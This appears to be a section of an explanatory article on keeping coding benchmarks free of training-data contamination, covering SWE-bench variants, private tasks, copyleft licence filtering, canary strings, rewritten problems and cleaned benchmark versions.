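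Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 depends less on task difficulty. The March version beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but was 0.6 points behind on the newest tasks. An improvement that appears only on the old benchmark would suggest contamination. However, the March version was also 2.6 points ahead on the January tasks. A difference of a few points could also be chance, since the published percentages imply only 117 tasks in January and 105 in March–April.

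Zhang and colleagues found an even larger gap. The coding agent OpenHands, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same settings on both benchmarks, solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Differences in the size of the fixes could explain much of this gap. The average fix changes 103 lines in SWE-bench-Live and 33 in the original SWE-bench, and almost a third of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. Within SWE-bench-Live, the agent solved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines.

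The agent's success rate on SWE-bench-Live showed no clear trend across issues from early 2024 to early 2025. If contamination had a large effect, the agent should also have done better on the older issues, because the model's version dates from February 2025 and its training data could have included few of the latest fixes.

Regular updates also make it harder to track progress, as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of SWE-rebench's 48 tasks from January 2026, according to the news site AI-Radar. In the next update it solved 65.3%, according to AI Productivity, but the organisers had also removed a limit of 80 steps per task. With 48 tasks, the standard error of a score is about seven points. The organisers have since moved from monthly updates to larger batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*.

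Static benchmarks avoid this problem but eventually stop separating the best models. By September 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97%, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Vals AI, which has archived the benchmark.

### Private tasks

Benchmark builders can also keep tasks private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 731 published tasks and 1,134 private ones. Of the private tasks, 858 come from public repositories similar to those behind the published tasks. If developers train on the published tasks, their models should do noticeably better on those than on the 858. The other 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups, so the fixes shouldn't be on GitHub either.

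Models did worse on the start-ups' code, but it's unclear by how much, because Deng and colleagues give two sets of results for the public tasks, one with a cost limit of $2. They don't specify which set is comparable with the results for the start-ups' code.

| Model | Public tasks, $2 limit | Public tasks, no stated cost limit | Commercial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |
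| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | Not reported | 17.8% |

For GPT-5, the gap is 10 or 26 points depending on the comparison. Contamination of the public tasks could explain part of it, but so could harder code or worse tests, and outsiders can't examine the commercial tasks to find out.

Keeping benchmark tasks private prevents outside checking, which is a serious drawback. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. The private tasks may have similar faults, but only people with access can find them. Al-Lawati and colleagues also warn that private benchmarks make independent verification harder.

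Tasks are also difficult to keep private during testing. To test a commercial model, evaluators normally have to send the tasks to its developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them. Deng and colleagues analysed the models' mistakes only on the public tasks, partly to avoid leaking the commercial ones.

Some benchmark builders write new tasks instead of taking them from a project's history, so that no solution is already public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) presents 100 tasks written by domain experts, 76 of them private, and checks them for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets. This check can find a task that resembles one in an existing benchmark, but not a task whose solution is in an ordinary GitHub project.

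### Copyleft licences as a barrier

Deng and colleagues took their public tasks only from copyleft projects, expecting companies to avoid training on this code for legal reasons. The licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading the code, so the protection depends on developers choosing to filter by licence and on their filters detecting every copy.

Hugging Face's filter for version 3 of The Stack should exclude the official repositories, but it can miss copies that have lost their licence file. The filter doesn't check the licence notices that many programmers put at the top of each source file, so a copied file can get into the corpus with its GPL notice intact.

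| Location of a GPL source file | Licence that version 3 assigns | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Original project, with a GPL licence file | GPL | No |
| Project with no licence file | None | Yes |
| Project with only an MIT licence file | MIT | Yes |
| MIT project that also has the GPL licence file in the same folder | Both | No |

The rules have also changed between versions. According to Kocetkov and colleagues, the first release of The Stack accepted three weaker copyleft licences (the MPL, EPL and LGPL). A benchmark built from LGPL projects would have had no protection from that release, but the next one dropped all three licences.

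Developers who crawl GitHub themselves may not filter by licence, and most don't publish enough about their data for outsiders to tell. The contamination OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro suggests that the licences didn't keep all the tasks out of training data.

### The Heap: copyleft code checked against known corpora

Researchers can search the main corpora for copies rather than rely on licences alone. *The Heap* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 32.7 million distinct files of copyleft code in 57 languages. The Heap contains source files but no problems or tests, though researchers can build tests from it, for instance by hiding part of a file and asking a model to complete it.

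Katzy and colleagues compared the files with versions 1 and 2 of The Stack and with three datasets based on GitHub's BigQuery tables. They first removed comments and whitespace, so that deleting a licence notice wouldn't hide a copy, then looked for identical files by hash and for near-duplicates with MinHash, using runs of seven characters and a similarity threshold of 0.7. They kept the matching files and labelled each with the corpora it matched. A researcher testing StarCoder2 can remove the files that match version 2, while someone testing a model trained on version 1 can keep more of the dataset.

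The example entry shows why a GPL licence isn't enough to keep a file out of a training corpus. The file, `kernel.lisp`, comes from yalo, a GPL-licensed project, and is labelled as having an exact copy in version 2 of The Stack but none in version 1. BigCode meant to exclude GPL code from both versions, but for version 2 it also accepted files with no detected licence. It may have taken the file from a copy without a licence, or failed to detect the licence in the original project.

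The Heap's labels don't cover every corpus. Katzy and colleagues left out the Pile because it no longer records each file's programming language, which they needed to know to remove comments correctly. The labels also omit version 3 of The Stack, which came out after they built the dataset. They say that comparing files with the corpora ensures that existing models haven't trained on the unlabelled ones, but this is too strong, because only the companies behind closed models can check files against those models' training data. Like other whole-file searches, the comparison also misses functions pasted into other files.

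### Canary strings, passwords and encryption

Canary strings, the random strings that can help testers detect contamination, can also help developers avoid training on a benchmark. The benchmark builder puts one in the benchmark's files. Before training, developers search their data for the string and delete any file that contains it. The search takes little compute and gives practically no false alarms. For a string of 32 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of an accidental match anywhere in the 113.7 TB of version 3 is less than one in 10²⁴.

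A canary string protects only the files that contain it. Suppose a benchmark has 164 problems in one file, with the canary on the first line. If someone copies problem 40 into a blog post or a GitHub project, the copy won't have the canary. Converting the file to another format can also remove the string, especially if it is in a comment. Putting a canary in every problem would help, but people may delete a line that looks meaningless, and translations or rewritten solutions won't include it.

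Canaries are even less useful for benchmarks like SWE-bench. A canary can mark the benchmark's own files, but not the fixes, which are in independently run projects such as Django.

A corpus builder can also remove canaries by accident. A random canary looks much like an access key, so the model that redacts version 3's training set might replace it with a placeholder. The benchmark problem would then stay in the corpus, but a later search for the canary would miss it. Developers can avoid this by searching the unredacted full corpus.

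OpenAI recommends strictly filtering out files that contain canary strings and publishing benchmarks with password protection, but it gives no measurements of how well either works. Encryption should stop a simple crawler. An encrypted file looks like random bytes, so a 10 KB file will almost certainly contain a null byte, and version 3's crawler drops any file that does. But benchmark users need the password, and any of them can upload the decrypted problems.

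### Altering or replacing the problems

Changing a problem so that it needs a different answer can defeat memorisation even if the original has leaked. One MBPP problem is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, as 73 is. A new version might be to check whether a number is nine more than its reverse, as 21 is. A model that repeats the old solution would wrongly accept 73 and reject 21.

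A drop in scores on a rewritten benchmark can be put down to memorisation only if the new version is as hard as the old one, which is difficult to ensure. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that rephrasing tends to make a benchmark less useful and change its difficulty. Renaming code has the same problem, as in the experiments with disguised SWE-bench repositories.

Researchers can instead write a new set of problems to match the old one. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an experiment with a private counterpart of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems, and Mistral's models were among those affected. If the new problems were equally hard, this suggests that some models had partly memorised GSM8K or learned patterns specific to it. The result may not apply to code, because a reference solution can be a common function that models have learned from many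 other programs.

New versions of a benchmark also need protection, because later models can train on them once they are public. A method that generates new versions automatically could just as easily produce training data.

### Benchmarks that models can use but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not train on. In their definition, a function φ transforms a dataset D. The transformed dataset φ(D) is contamination-resistant for a model M if M can still perform the task from it, but training M on it doesn't improve the model's general performance. They add three requirements:

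- Recovering the original text from φ(D) should be impractical.
- The model should give about the same output as it would for the original: $\mathcal{M}(\phi(\mathcal{D})) \approx \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{D})$.
- Evaluators should be able to convert φ(D) for use with other models.

Their method relies on how language models generate text. As a model reads a problem, it computes two lists of numbers for each token in each of its layers, called keys and values. It stores these so that it doesn't have to process the problem again for every new word. For a problem of t tokens and a model with L layers, the benchmark builder would publish:

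$$\left(\{K^{(l)}_{1:t}, V^{(l)}_{1:t}\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h_t^{(L-1)},\; Y\right)$$

K and V are the stored keys and values, h is the model's internal state for the last token at the second-to-last layer, and Y is the answer in ordinary text. A model can continue from K, V and h without receiving the problem's text, whereas standard training needs that text.

The first two requirements are hard to satisfy together. A model that responds as if it had read the problem might also repeat it when asked, and anyone could then save the text. A developer could also load the stored numbers, add the published answer and train the model to predict it.

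The proposal is also poorly suited to code. Al-Lawati and colleagues consider it safe to publish answers because a model can't connect them with the missing questions. But a programming solution often reveals its question, for example through a function name like `sum_series`. The stored numbers would also take up a lot of space. For a model with 32 layers and two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, each token needs about 131 KB. A 150-token problem would need 20 MB, and a repository with hundreds of thousands of tokens would need tens of gigabytes.

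Converting the numbers for another model is the least certain step. Al-Lawati and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers joined parts of different networks with little loss of performance. Those results make conversion plausible, but a benchmark would need it to be accurate enough that errors don't affect the scores.

### Dates, exclusion lists and removal logs

Corpus builders can make separation easier by setting and publishing a cutoff date for collection. Hugging Face finished the crawl for version 3 on 7 August 2025, so the corpus can't contain a fix written after that date. However, the developer of a model trained on version 3 may have added newer data that includes the fix.

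For older benchmarks, a developer can list the source projects and exclude them. To remove SWE-bench's 12 projects from version 3, the developer could start with GitHub's numeric IDs, which are more reliable than names because projects sometimes change names. Version 3 also records which project each fork came from, so the developer can exclude forks of the 12. To find whole-file copies in other projects, the developer can use the repository lists and cluster numbers that Hugging Face includes in the full corpus.

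A public removal log could preserve some of the evidence that opt-outs remove, without republishing the code. For each removed file, it would list the hash, the last corpus version that included the file and the reason for removal. An auditor with a copy of a benchmark solution could compute its hash and look it up, though this would find only exact copies.

Version 3 has something similar, a list of files that leaves out their contents and includes files excluded for technical reasons such as size. It's unclear whether the list also includes files excluded because of their licences. Hugging Face calls the list complete, but the list's licence field allows only two values, permissive and no licence.

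### Cleaned versions of existing benchmarks

Removing leaked items from a benchmark is much easier than removing them from a model's training data. Zhou and colleagues removed 1,530 leaked items across all 83 benchmarks they studied, including every QuixBugs program, and published the cleaned benchmarks as LessLeak-Bench.

The remaining items are clean only relative to the StarCoder data that Zhou and colleagues searched. Another search found the fixes for 78.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks (about 394 of 500) in The Stack v2. Even if all 53 tasks that Zhou and colleagues removed were among these, about 341 of the 447 tasks in the cleaned version would still have their fixes there. The cleaned version is therefore a poor choice for testing StarCoder2, which was trained on The Stack v2.

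The search method also affects which problems are removed. Zhou and colleagues removed only three HumanEval problems, so their cleaned version still has at least 28 of the 31 problems for which Riddell and colleagues found perfect matches in The Stack. Many of those matches, however, are common one-line functions.

Removing items can also change a benchmark's difficulty, so a score on the cleaned version isn't directly comparable with one on the original. To compare two models trained on different corpora, researchers should test both on the items that are clean for both. They can do this only if they can search each corpus, and the more corpora they include, the fewer items are likely to remain.
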